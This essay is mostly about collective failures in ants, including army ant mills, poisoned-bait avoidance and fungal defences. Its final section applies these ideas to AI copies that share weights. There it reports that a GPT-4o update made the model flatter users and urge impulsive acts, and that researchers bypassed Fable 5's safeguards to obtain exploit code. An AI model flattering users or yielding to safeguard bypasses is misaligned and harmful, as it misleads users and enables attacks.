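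The repellent that Pharaoh's ants put on branches without food might also keep a colony from getting stuck on a poor route, but *Distributed Pharaoh System for Network Routing* (2012) notes that researchers did not yet know whether it does. The repellent might only save foragers from walking down empty branches.

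## Army ants marching in a circle

The colonies in the bridge experiments stayed on a poor path, but it still led to food. Army ants can get caught in a closed loop, called an *ant mill*. The most famous mill was 1,200 feet (366 metres) around and lasted for at least a day.

### Beebe's loop in British Guiana

The American naturalist William Beebe found this mill at Kartabo, a research station in what is now Guyana. In *Edge of the Jungle*, Beebe (1921) writes that a colony of *Eciton burchellii* had formed its bivouac near the station's outhouse. He and his colleagues broke up the bivouac and killed about three-quarters of the ants with chemicals. Late that afternoon, the survivors still raided a small wasp nest and took its brood. That night, they were wandering with no common direction.

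At six the next morning, Beebe saw a broad column hurrying past the laboratory steps towards the river. He traced it back to the outhouse, then followed it forwards down to the beach. From there it went through thick undergrowth and a hollow log, up the bank and through light jungle, back to the outhouse. The two ends of the column met on a fallen log, a few feet from the site of the old bivouac.

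Most of the ants carried eggs or larvae, and many carried food, including larvae from the wasp nest. Army ants carry their brood when they move to a new site, so these ants had probably set out for one. Beebe doesn't explain how the loop closed. Perhaps the front of the column wandered back towards the old bivouac, met the trail the ants behind were still using, and followed it.

Beebe did not count the ants, but a single file with one ant every five centimetres would have held more than 7,000, and in many places the column was six ants wide. He also collected from the column several kinds of beetle and fly that live and travel with army ants. One round beetle kept stopping to rest, let the ants run over it, and then hurried on.

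An hour of heavy rain at noon almost emptied the loop. When the sun came out, the ants formed up again and followed the same route. Either the scent survived the rain or enough ants stayed in place to guide the others.

Beebe timed the ants carrying loads at 2 to 2.75 inches a second and concluded that a lap took about two and a half hours. Popular accounts still repeat that figure, but his measurements don't support it. The loop was 14,400 inches long, so a lap took two hours at the lower speed and just under an hour and a half at the higher one.

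Beebe also guessed that the ants had gone round perhaps 15 times, or about 5.5 kilometres. At the speeds he measured, that would take 22 to 30 hours, which roughly fits a column he found one morning and saw failing the next. At two and a half hours a lap, 15 laps would take more than 37 hours.

The column was still moving at midnight. By the second morning, many ants had weakened and dropped their loads, and the pace had slowed. The traffic thinned to a sparse single file. Then one exhausted ant strayed off along the beach, confusing the ants behind her. Several followed her scent instead of the old trail, and the rest of the column followed them down the beach and into the jungle.

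Beebe thought only total exhaustion could have broken the circle. Exhaustion may have helped by making ants stray and by thinning the column. While the column was six ants wide, the scent of a single stray could hardly have drawn others off the main trail. Once only a thin file remained, a few ants were enough to lead the others away.

Beebe describes dropped loads all along the route but gives no number of dead, so it is unclear how many ants died in the mill and how many left it earlier. He wondered whether the survivors would found a new colony. They would have needed a queen, and he doesn't mention seeing one in the column.

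### Groups cut off from their colony

Schneirla (1944), in *A unique case of circular milling in ants*, discusses two other mills. One formed outdoors on Barro Colorado Island, Panama, among *Eciton praedator*. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler had described the other, a laboratory case in *Eciton schmitti*. Biologists now place these species in the genera *Labidus* and *Neivamyrmex*, so mills are not limited to *Eciton burchellii*. Schneirla also compared ant mills with circling in schools of fish and in processionary caterpillars, which follow one another in a line.

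The biologist Frédéric Delsuc drew on Schneirla's work in a 2003 essay that the New Statesman quotes. According to Delsuc, a mill forms when something disturbs the scent communication during a raid and separates a group of foragers from the main column. These ants then run in a tight circle "until they all die from exhaustion".

Couzin and Franks (2002), in *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants*, similarly write that mills form when moderate numbers of army ants are away from their colony and confined to a small area. This can happen in a laboratory, or outdoors during exceptionally severe rain.

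Both conditions make it easier for a trail to close into a loop. Heavy rain can wash away part of the route home, leaving a stranded group little to follow but its own fresh scent. In a dish, the walls keep turning the ants back towards places they have already marked. HuffPost's *Ant Mill Makes Swarming Creatures Commit Mass Suicide* cites the biologist Alex Wild, who noted that a few ants exploring a coffee cup can start to circle. It also cites the entomologist Sanford Porter, who explains that a mill can begin when the ant at the front loops round and follows another ant in the same group.

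Popular accounts often make mills sound larger and more deadly than the evidence supports. A-Z Animals describes a colony that circles until it dies. *Eciton burchellii* colonies can have half a million workers or more, and the groups described by Delsuc and by Couzin and Franks are only the part that has lost contact with the rest. Discover Wildlife's description of "many hundreds" of ants separated from the main route is more accurate. A mill of that size would contain at most a few tenths of one percent of a large colony. Beebe's mill may have held most of what was left of its colony, but he and his colleagues had destroyed the colony's bivouac and killed most of its members the day before.

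Mills don't always kill every ant in them. Beebe's ants broke the cycle, although Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015), which quotes him, states that there is "no way to break the cycle". Delsuc's account suggests that all the ants in a small, isolated group can die, but there are too few well-described mills to estimate how often that happens.

### How the ants end up going the same way

After a period of disorder, the ants in a mill all end up walking in the same direction. The closed trail doesn't explain this, because ants could go round it both ways, as they do on an ordinary raid trail, where some are leaving the bivouac and others are bringing prey home. Couzin and Franks used a computer simulation to show how this can happen without a leader.

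They based the simulation on film of *Eciton burchellii* raids in Panama. From the paths of 226 ants on an 11-centimetre stretch of trail, they measured how fast the ants walked, how quickly they sped up or slowed down, and how close they came before reacting to one another. The simulated ants were 0.8 centimetres long and tried to walk at 13 centimetres a second, about twice as fast as Beebe's burdened ants.

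Every fiftieth of a second, each simulated ant checks for other ants within 0.4 centimetres of the centre of her body, or within 1.2 centimetres in a wedge-shaped area ahead of her. If she detects one, she turns away from it and slows down. Otherwise, she turns towards the antenna that detects more scent, with some random error. Her antennae can saturate on a very strong trail.

Couzin and Franks put 50 of these ants on a straight 50-centimetre trail at random positions, facing either way. An ant that walked off one end reappeared at the other, so the trail worked like a closed ring. To measure how much the ants agreed on a direction, they added up all the ants' velocities and scaled the result from 0 to 1. When all the ants move at full speed, the score is 0 if 25 go each way, 0.6 if 40 go one way and 10 the other, and 1 if all 50 go the same way.

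With suitable settings, the ants settled on one direction, determined by chance, within a minute of simulated time. At first, slightly more ants happened to be going one way, so those in the minority met more oncoming ants and were more likely to turn round. Each ant that turned enlarged the majority, so the few still going the other way met even more oncoming ants.

The larger group has an advantage because an ant usually turns round only after repeated encounters. Suppose 30 ants are going clockwise and 20 anticlockwise. If a single encounter were enough, and both ants were equally likely to turn, then on average as many ants would switch one way as the other. The majority could then grow only by chance.

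Now suppose an ant turns round only if she meets two oncoming ants in quick succession. The chance of this rises roughly with the square of the number of ants coming towards her. With 30 clockwise ants and 20 anticlockwise ants, the number of anticlockwise ants that turn is proportional to 20 × 30², or 18,000, and the number of clockwise ants that turn to 30 × 20², or 12,000, so the larger group gains three ants for every two it loses. At 40 against 10, it gains four for every one. This model is much simpler than the simulation, but it shows why a small majority tends to grow, much as a small lead did on the double bridge.

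The result depends on how quickly an ant can turn to avoid others and on how wide an area she can sense ahead of her. Couzin and Franks varied both and averaged 100 runs for each combination.

| Property of the simulated ants | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Turning speed when avoiding others | Ants need many collisions before they turn round, and they slow down and block the trail | Ants change direction at almost every encounter, so no common direction emerges |
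| Width of the area they sense ahead | Ants fail to notice others in their way | Ants keep dodging others that they would not have hit |

Agreement was strongest at intermediate values. In the example that Couzin and Franks illustrate, the ants sensed a 90-degree wedge and could turn up to 1,000 degrees a second, enough to reverse direction in about a fifth of a second.

The simulation shows how ants on a closed trail can come to agree on a direction, but not how the loop forms, how long it lasts or how the ants escape. The closed trail is there from the start, the ants add no scent to it, and its scent doesn't fade. The simulated ants don't tire, lose their loads or die. It is also unclear whether Beebe's ants went through this process, because they might already have been marching in one direction when the loop closed.

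The same study helps explain why ordinary columns don't all become one-way. When army ants on a natural raid trail are forced to turn around, they soon return to their original direction, whether or not they touch other ants, so they evidently have some sense of which way they were going. In the film, ants leaving the bivouac mostly used the two edges of the trail, while those returning used the middle.

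Couzin and Franks reproduced these lanes by giving each simulated ant a preferred direction and making outbound ants turn away more sharply than returning ones. Traffic flowed best when the ants gave equal weight to their preferred direction and their immediate surroundings. Ants with almost no preferred direction were too easily turned back by others, while those with too strong a preference did not give way and caused jams. Ants in a mill may have lost whatever normally gives them a preferred direction, so nothing offsets the pressure to join the majority. Couzin and Franks did not test this in a real mill.

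### Why natural selection has not removed mills

Delsuc's essay presents mills as a downside of the army ants' way of life. These ants hunt in groups, move often and have wingless queens that produce enormous numbers of young. A worker can't survive well alone, so she has to stay with the others. In a passage that Treehugger quotes, Delsuc calls the "pathological" behaviour "footprints left by the evolutionary trajectory in which these ants have been trapped".

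Army ants' traits depend on one another. A wingless queen can't fly away to found a colony, so colonies multiply by splitting, and both halves need workers. A large colony of predators needs a lot of prey, so it benefits from hunting in masses and moving often. Nearly blind ants can do this only if they follow scent and stay close together. A mutation that made workers leave the trail more readily might save some from mills, but it would also cause more to lose their colony.

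Couzin and Franks provide some evidence for this trade-off. They note that certain army ants weave very little when following a trail, probably because they make few errors in sensing it. Losing the trail can help other kinds of ants find new food, but it can separate an army ant from the swarm. Couzin and Franks also suggest that the ability to agree on a direction, which makes all the ants in a mill go the same way, helps the colony choose where to raid.

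These benefits could explain why mills persist even if the ants are not trapped in any stronger sense. A single *Eciton burchellii* raid can bring home more than 30,000 prey items. If a mill occasionally kills several hundred of a colony's half a million workers, the loss is small, and natural selection against mills would be weak. Nobody knows how common mills are, though Schneirla called his case "unique". Mills alone don't show that army ants are trapped, which would require evidence that they would do better with a different way of life but cannot evolve it.

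Circling may be useful in some animals. The small beach-dwelling worm *Symsagittifera roscoffensis*, for example, needs sunlight. *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach* suggests that the worms' mills pull in others from the edges and gather them into dense mats that catch the light. In experiments, small mills had empty centres and larger ones had full centres, as this explanation predicts. Nobody has found a comparable benefit for army ants, whose mills keep them away from food and shelter.

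Delsuc's idea of a trap also draws on the ants' ancestry. In 2003, the entomologist Seán Brady concluded that the army ant way of life evolved only once and that the army ants of both the Old World and the New World inherited it. If so, it has lasted a very long time in many species. This may be because the ants could not easily abandon it, or because it kept working well.

Later research has challenged the single origin of army ants. Their ancestry is hard to reconstruct because their subfamily, the Dorylinae, split into many branches in quick succession early in its history, leaving few genetic differences to show the order in which they split. *Generic revision of the ant subfamily Dorylinae (Hymenoptera, Formicidae)* dates the common ancestor of all living members to 70 to 100 million years ago. *The rise of army ants and their relatives*, a 2014 study, describes the relationships among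 the main groups as almost completely unresolved until then.

*Independent evolution of a living bridge* (2026) cites more recent work by the entomologist Marek Borowiec, who concluded that the New World and Old World army ants evolved their way of life separately. Similar combinations of traits have evolved outside the Dorylinae, and *Queen Specific Exocrine Glands in Legionary Ants* gives *Onychomyrmex* and *Leptanilla* as examples.

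Some army ant traits may still have a single origin. Meurville and colleagues traced large colonies to an ancestor that four genera of New World army ants shared with *Aenictus*, an Old World genus, about 100 million years ago. Large colonies might therefore have evolved first, with other traits following separately in each lineage. The evidence is limited because colony sizes are hard to compare across species. Across the ant family tree, Meurville and colleagues found that changes from large colonies to medium ones were about as frequent as the reverse, so the evolution of large colonies is not generally irreversible.

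An experiment on clonal raider ants suggests how mass raids could have evolved more than once. These ants live in much smaller colonies than army ants, and a scout finds prey before the others set out. Rockefeller University's *When ant colonies get bigger, new foraging behavior emerges* describes how the raids became more like those of army ants as researchers gradually enlarged the colonies. Part of the shift to mass raids may therefore require only more ants, not new rules for each ant. Larger groups might also be more prone to mills, but the experiment did not test that.

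Repeated origins of the army ant way of life make it less likely that mills are the legacy of one ancient event. The way of life could still be a trap that several lineages entered independently and then couldn't leave. To find out, biologists would have to look for species that have given it up. They could also compare mills in the two main lineages, since the ants that Beebe, Wheeler and Schneirla described all belonged to the New World one. If Old World army ants form mills under the same conditions, the cause is more likely to be the way of life than something peculiar to the New World ants.

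## Colonies that drop a bad food source or avoid infected nestmates

Ants can stop using a shared channel that harms them, although army ants in a mill keep following a circular trail. Argentine ants abandon some poisoned feeders within hours. Black garden ants change which nestmates they touch after foragers return carrying spores of a deadly fungus.

### Six hours at a poisoned feeder

Zanola and colleagues studied Argentine ants on the campus of the University of Buenos Aires, where the main trails can last for months or years. They set up two small wooden bridges at least seven metres apart on the same main trail, each leading to a platform with drops of sugar water. Once ants were using both bridges, the researchers opened larger feeders, with plain sugar water on one platform and sugar water containing 3% boric acid on the other.

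In six trials, traffic towards the poisoned feeder fell by 43% after three hours, 70% after five and 79% after six, and then levelled off. Traffic towards the plain feeder tended to rise. In five longer trials, visits to the poisoned feeder dropped by about 75% by the next morning and stayed low for the rest of the four days.

The ants did not reject the poison by taste. When Zanola and colleagues put drops beside the trails, 98% of the ants that touched a drop with boric acid drank from it, the same share as for plain sugar water. Only 16% drank from drops that contained bitter quinine. The ants weren't full either, since they kept visiting the plain feeder. Deaths can't explain the decline in traffic to the poisoned feeder. Only seven of the 120 ants that drank the bait in the laboratory had died after six hours. Outdoors, the main trail beside the poisoned feeder was as busy as before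 on the morning when traffic to the feeder was down by about 75%.

Illness is harder to rule out, because the laboratory test counted only deaths, and a sick forager might stay in the nest or lay less scent. Im and colleagues found fewer ants foraging after a colony drank a single drop containing 0.2% boric acid, and the bait in Buenos Aires was 15 times as strong. But illness doesn't explain why ants still using the main trail began to walk around the feeder. In several trials, they formed a new path that left the main trail and rejoined it a couple of metres past the bridge.

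These detours suggest that the ants avoided the place. Traffic on the main trail fell beside the poisoned feeder after about a day, and the decline extended four metres in each direction after about two days. Nothing changed at the plain feeder, at least seven metres away, so the ants were not avoiding sugar water in general. They might also have refused the poisoned food elsewhere, but the experiment didn't test this because the poison stayed in one place.

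Zanola and colleagues suggested that sick ants may have avoided the place where they last fed, and that a scent signal may have kept others away. *Corpse-associated odours elicit avoidance in invasive ants* (2023) reports that Argentine ants also avoided baits associated with the smell of corpses, although their feeding preferences did not change significantly. Boric acid, however, kills too few ants in the first hours for corpses to have started the decline.

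The 3% boric acid in the experiment is within the range that Rust and colleagues classed as delayed-action, yet the feeder lost about four-fifths of its traffic in six hours. A slow poison is therefore not enough to make a bait effective. Zanola and colleagues advise pest controllers to get as much bait as possible into the nest within the first two hours, and perhaps to change the bait and move it after three. They used a strong dose partly to speed up the response, so ants might keep visiting a weaker bait for longer.

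Abandonment also makes bait trials harder to interpret, because researchers often judge a bait by counting ants near it. In a blog post about the study, *Ants Evade Harmful Foods Through Active Abandonment*, one of the researchers describes ants that quickly disappeared from indoors after baiting, while their trails on the other side of the wall stayed the same. This happened even with a thick bait that the ants hardly drank. Zanola and colleagues also cite an earlier field trial in which ant traffic fell by 78% within six hours of baiting with thiamethoxam. That bait was 20 times as strong as the upper limit for a delayed-action thiamethoxam bait in Rust and colleagues' tests, so early deaths may have contributed to the drop.

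### The stronger competitor eats the poison

Ants can also avoid a poison because other ants keep them away from it. Buczkowski and Bennett (2008), in *Detrimental Effects of Highly Efficient Interference Competition*, tested this with Argentine ants and odorous house ants, a North American species with nests, trails and food preferences similar to those of Argentine ants. Each species had one nest with 500 workers and five queens. Tubes about three metres long connected the two nests to a shared feeding area. In some trials, this area contained bait with abamectin, a poison from the same family as the one that sterilised fire ant queens in Williams's tests. The table shows the average share of workers that had died after seven days, with five trials for each combination.

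| Conditions | Argentine ants | Odorous house ants |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned bait, no competitor | 94% | 81% |
| Competitor, no poisoned bait | 32% | 91% |
| Competitor and poisoned bait | 92% | 30% |

When the two species met at food without poison, the Argentine ants found it first, recruited quickly and drove the house ants off. They also invaded the house ants' nests and killed most of the workers. With poisoned bait, they again dominated the feeding area, but most of the Argentine workers died and most of the house ants survived. The Argentine ants got most of the poison because they recruited quickly and controlled the food, which normally makes them the better competitors.

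Buczkowski and Bennett conclude that the Argentine ants protected the house ants by keeping them away from the bait. The house ants did not recognise the bait as harmful, since 81% of them died when they had it to themselves. The poison probably also helped by weakening the Argentine ants, because 91% of the house ants died when Argentine ants drove them off and there was no bait, compared with only 30% when there was.

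With both a competitor and bait present, 44% of the Argentine queens and 16% of the house ant queens died, but this difference was not statistically significant. More than half of the Argentine queens survived the week, although nearly all their workers died.

Buczkowski and Bennett suggest that pest controllers could use this effect to poison an invader while sparing native ants. They had not tried it outdoors, where the result might depend on how the bait is spread. Argentine ants can monopolise a pile of bait more easily than granules scattered from an aircraft. A more aggressive native species might also hold on to the bait and die. In an earlier urban study that supports the basic effect, researchers wanted to kill both Argentine ants and little black ants, but competition at the bait protected the losing species.

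### Black garden ants respond to a fungus

Once foragers have brought a disease home, a colony can't avoid it just by leaving a feeder, but it can change which ants touch each other. Stroeymeyt, Grasse and colleagues tracked 22 colonies of black garden ants to look for such a change (*Social network plasticity decreases disease transmission in a eusocial insect*, 2018). They put coded tags on 2,266 ants, including the queens, and cameras recorded the ants' positions every half second, according to IST Austria's *For ants, unity is strength* (2018).

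Before the researchers introduced a disease, nurses, the young workers that tend the brood, already mostly touched other nurses, and foragers mostly touched other foragers. The more time an ant spent outside, the fewer nestmates she touched. In simulations, an infection therefore spread more slowly if it started with a frequent forager than with a nurse.

Stroeymeyt and colleagues then removed foragers making up 10% of the workers in each colony. In 11 colonies, they treated these ants with spores of *Metarhizium brunneum*, a fungus that spreads by contact and can kill ants. In the other 11, they used a spore-free liquid. They returned the ants, waited two hours and tracked the colonies for another 24 hours.

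Compared with the control colonies, the exposed colonies split more sharply into groups, and the chains of contact between ants became longer. The queen became more distant from the workers in the contact network. Both treated and untreated foragers spent more time outside the nest, while nurses stayed closer to the brood and moved it deeper into the nest. Since the spores take a day or two to enter an ant's body, these changes came before any infection, so neither sickness nor manipulation by the fungus can explain them.

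After a day, the untreated foragers carried significantly more fungus than the queen or the nurses, so the queen was fairly well protected. To estimate how much of this protection came from the new pattern of contacts, the researchers simulated the spread of spores through the contacts recorded before and after the treatment. The change made the queen and the nurses less likely to receive a high dose and more likely to receive a low one. It made no significant difference to the untreated foragers.

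A low dose of the fungus may immunise an ant against it without killing her. To check that the simulated doses mattered, Stroeymeyt and colleagues exposed another 11 colonies and watched them for nine days. From about the fourth day, workers with a high predicted dose died at more than twice the rate of those with a low one. All 11 queens survived. The evidence that the change in contacts itself protected the queen still comes largely from simulation, because every colony with the disease was free to respond to it.

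Colonies don't need to cut off every exposed ant to get this effect. *Identification of effective spreaders in contact networks using dynamical influence* analysed the same tracking data and found that some exposed ants still had long contacts with nestmates, but the queen was clearly separated from the exposed ants.

Other social insects do not always respond this way. *Immune challenges increase network centrality in a queenless ant* reports that challenged ants became more connected rather than less. *Centrality of Hygienic Honey Bee Workers in Colony Social Networks* looked at bees that had recently done hygienic tasks and did not generally find the changes in contact that earlier studies had reported in sick insects. The study covered only two colonies, for an hour each, and the bees were not necessarily infected.

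### Compartments in the nest

When nurses mostly touch other nurses and foragers mostly touch other foragers, the colony has *compartments*, groups with many contacts inside them and few between them. A fungus that a forager brings in can then reach the queen only through the few ants that connect the groups.

These compartments do less to stop food. In carpenter ants, Greenwald, Eckmann and Feinerman found hardly any subgroups that fed mostly among themselves. *Social, spatial, and temporal organization in a complex insect society* reports that active foragers took part in about two more food exchanges than nest workers and shared food with more nestmates. It describes contact with foragers as "a necessary risk". A colony can keep foragers away from its nurses for much of the time, but it still has to bring in food, and any poisoned bait enters the same way.

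Ants can also build compartments. *Architectural immunity* (2025), a study led by Luke Leckie, examined how black garden ants dig their nests when some of them carry fungal spores. The researchers let groups of 180 workers dig in soil for a day, added 20 more ants with or without spores, and scanned the nests in three dimensions over the next six days (University of Bristol, *Ants alter their nest networks to prevent epidemics, study finds*). Groups with exposed ants dug entrances that were farther apart and chambers with fewer direct connections.

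In simulations of disease spreading through the scanned nests, the altered layout lowered the risk of receiving a high dose of spores. Isolation of the simulated ants that carried spores also reduced transmission more in the nests dug by exposed groups than in the others. As in the 2018 study, the benefit was found in simulated epidemics, though the nests were real.

Walls also make it harder for a colony to coordinate. In *Modular nest structure influences activity cycle synchronisation in ant colonies*, Richardson, Rüegg and colleagues (2026) kept 13 colonies of acorn ants for six days in a one-chamber nest and six days in a two-chamber nest with the same total area. In the two-chamber nest, nurses and foragers spent less time in contact with each other and more with their own group.

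Acorn ants become active together about every 20 minutes, in waves that start deep in the nest. When a wall divided the nest into two chambers, this rhythm weakened across the colony. Ants that moved between the two groups partly offset the loss by walking faster and spending more time in contact with foragers. Those ants could presumably also carry a disease or poison across, so the colony regained some coordination by partly reopening the route that the wall had narrowed. It is unclear whether the weaker rhythm harmed the colony. Richardson and colleagues note that the cycles might help with brood care or might have no function, and the experiment did not show a loss of food or brood.

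### Poisons that give no early sign

A colony can respond to a danger only if some of its members detect it. Stroeymeyt and colleagues think the ants may have recognised the fungus by the smell or feel of its spores, which would explain why they reacted before any of them was ill. Ants can respond to a poison without smell or taste only once it has begun to affect them, whereas people can warn AI agents about harmful text before the agents encounter it. In Buenos Aires the ants responded after about three hours, by which time many foragers had carried boric acid home. They could carry home far more of a poison that takes a day to cause any discomfort, though Zanola and colleagues tested only one poison.

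Ants can sometimes connect a food with harm that comes later. Leafcutter ants feed leaves to a fungus that they grow for food, and they stop collecting leaves that damage it. According to Zanola and colleagues, laboratory colonies began to reject such leaves about six hours after adding them to the fungus garden, and clearly rejected them after 10 hours. The ants recognise the leaves by scent. If a bait smells only of ordinary sugar, they may be able to identify it only by where they found it.

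Some defences against a fungus, such as grooming and removing corpses, can help a poison like fipronil spread. Willeput and Detrain (2026), in *Prophylaxis in ant societies*, found that yellow meadow ant colonies that were more vulnerable to a fungus tended to remove corpses faster at first. They suggest that quick removal may compensate for this vulnerability. In a colony poisoned with fipronil, the same habit could expose more workers to the poison sooner, although the study did not involve insecticide.

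Dilution doesn't always help either. Spreading a fungus thinly can leave many ants with a harmless or even useful dose. Spreading fipronil helps only if each share is too small to kill, and in Buczkowski and Wossler's smaller groups the shares were still lethal.

Living parasites can also get past these defences. *Within the fortress* describes ants infected with a specialised parasite. In 585 hours of video, no healthy ant attacked them, and six days after infection nestmates shared food with them about as often as with healthy ants. Such a parasite may have evolved to avoid detection, but an unspecialised fungus can also go unnoticed or fail to change the ants' behaviour. Several ant species avoid food carrying *Metarhizium* spores, but *A fungus infected environment does not alter the behaviour of foraging ants* reports that ants kept foraging as usual on contaminated ground. The defence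 therefore depends more on whether ants notice the threat in time and have a suitable response than on whether the threat is alive.

### The food a cautious colony loses

A colony that avoids contact also loses some of the benefits of contact, and for odorous house ants the loss can be large. When Argentine ants were present, the average number of odorous house ants in the feeding area fell from 20 to five, even without poison. Giving up the food saved them only when it was poisoned. Outdoors, where most food is safe, Argentine ants displace them from up to 90% of baits, and one survey found no odorous house ants in invaded areas.

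Losing its trails can also harm a colony, as the low body fat of the Argentine ants in the New Zealand vineyard suggests. People disrupted those trails, but a colony that abandoned its trails to protect itself would face a similar problem. Stroeymeyt and colleagues did not report whether the brood or queen received less food after the colonies changed their contacts. Their main recordings covered only a day, which is probably too short for a food shortage to have much effect.

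A simulation gives a rough idea of how much reduced recruitment harms a colony. *Sublethal costs of infection reduce performance of collective tasks in social insects* (Rajagopal, Sasaki and Hall, 2026) modelled rock ants, which recruit by leading one nestmate at a time to food. Each simulated colony had 100 workers and foraged for 90 minutes. The researchers made infected ants slower, less able to find food or less likely to take part in recruitment, then calculated the energy in the food the colony brought home minus the energy its foragers used.

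Reduced recruitment alone lowered the colony's energy gain less than an equally large reduction in walking speed, because a slow ant takes longer at every stage, while recruitment matters only after an ant has found food. With 10% of the workers infected, even the most severe effects lowered the colony's gain by at most about 10%. When infection was common and infected ants were only half as likely to take part in recruitment, each healthy ant brought home about 40% less energy on average, because fewer nestmates could lead her to food or follow her there. Rajagopal and colleagues treat this withdrawal as a symptom of disease, but a healthy ant that avoided nestmates to protect herself would cause much the same loss.

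Leafcutter ants that have learned to reject a kind of leaf because it damaged their fungus keep rejecting it for up to 17 weeks, even when the leaves no longer contain the harmful substance.

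## One change that reaches every copy of an AI model

A poison spreads through an ant colony from ant to ant, and along the way it becomes diluted or disables its carriers. A change to an AI model doesn't have to pass from copy to copy. A language model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and the developer stores in files. All copies of a model use the same weights, so when the developer replaces the files on its servers, every copy running there changes, however many there are.

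### Alike enough to work as one

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. Someone could save the state of such an emulation and start any number of copies from it. The copies would begin with the same motives, so tests on some would reveal the loyalties of the rest. Shulman uses *superorganism*, a word for insect colonies, to describe a group of related emulations that would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could cooperate without contracts or courts, and its copies could staff a whole army, bureaucracy and police force.

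The copies might diverge as their experiences differed. Shulman's remedy is to delete each one after a short period of work and start a fresh one from the saved state. This would also remove anything harmful that a copy had picked up while working. But a fault in the saved state would recur in every fresh copy, and anyone who altered that state would alter every copy later started from it.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, but much of this applies to other software too. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists well-aligned goals among the benefits of duplicating digital minds, and notes that some could also share memories. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical company staffed entirely by AI, in which a central model sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn. A good idea would then reach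 the whole firm intact. The essay gives this scenario only a 25% chance of being roughly right. If it is right, an error or a planted falsehood could spread through the firm the same way.

Today's AI copies share their weights and training, but they share memory only where someone has set up a common store, such as files that a whole team of agents can read. (An *agent* here is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser.) Whatever the copies share sits in a few places, so one change there can alter all of them. For example, a flaw in the weights is in every copy from the start.

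Because the copies are so alike, an input that misleads one will probably mislead many others, so an attacker can rehearse in private on a single copy. Tampering with the weights before release would be harder but would reach every copy. The same likeness helps people who want to stop a misaligned population, meaning copies that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. They can learn about the whole population by testing a few copies, and they can replace or switch off the rest without hunting for each one. But they have to notice the problem and control the computers that the copies run on.

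### One failure in a hundred

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause directly makes many units fail at once, rather than the failure spreading from unit to unit. Such failures can leave the average failure rate unchanged, which makes them easy to overlook.

Suppose a company gives 1,000 agents one task each, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing. On average, 10 agents will fail, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the number will usually be between 4 and 16. If the agents always fail together, all 1,000 will fail 1% of the time, and none will fail the rest of the time.

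Real agents probably fall somewhere between these extremes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model in which agents all succeed or fail together with some probability and are otherwise independent. In the middle row of the table, that probability is 10%.

| How the 1,000 agents fail | Average failures | Chance that none fails | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
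| Independently | 10 | 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
| Together 10% of the time, otherwise independently | 10 | About 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Always together | 10 | 99% | 1% |

Agents whose failures are even weakly linked can all fail at once, which would practically never happen if they failed independently. A company can plan for 10 failures by keeping some spare agents, but spares don't help if they fail along with the rest.

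Voting has the same weakness. Suppose three agents answer each question, each is wrong 1% of the time, and the system fails if at least two are wrong. With independent errors, the system fails about once in 3,400 questions. If a tenth of each agent's errors come from a shared cause, that cause alone makes all three wrong once in 1,000 questions, and adding more agents of the same kind can't bring the failure rate below that. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes that the program that combines the votes can fail too.

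Long before language models, software engineers tried to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write the same program. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson tested this approach and found that separately written versions could still fail together. AI copies have much less protection against shared faults than those programs, since they don't have separate authors.

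### The update that flattered everyone

In April 2025, the AI company OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update reached at most that many people, since it lasted only a few days and some may have used other models.

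OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a stage of training in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to improve the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

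OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model was ready measured flattery. It launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger trial of the same kind might not have helped, because people who enjoy flattery give it good ratings. The Argentine ants in Buenos Aires likewise drank boric acid as readily as plain sugar water, and avoided it only hours later.

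The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt* (the instructions a company places before each conversation), and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

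The faulty update therefore took about two days to reach all its users and was gone about four days later. Both the update and the repair went through OpenAI's servers, so nobody had to find out which copies had the fault. The update also didn't weaken as it reached more copies, whereas one sprayed ant carries only enough fipronil to kill a few hundred others. But restoring the old model couldn't undo the advice people had already received, and OpenAI's two accounts include no estimate of how much harm that advice did.

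### Two models withdrawn in one evening

A central change can also stop AI copies without altering how they behave. On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that use it to defend software. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it would disable both models for every customer. Fortune (2026) reports that access ended late that evening.

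The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but it affected everyone because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company's other models kept running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could do the same. The company had an interest in playing down the finding, but it named the models it had tested, which makes its claim easier to check.

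The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses. According to the company, the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and blocked requests go to an older model. It also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic describes this as a change to the safeguards around Fable 5, not as new training for the model.

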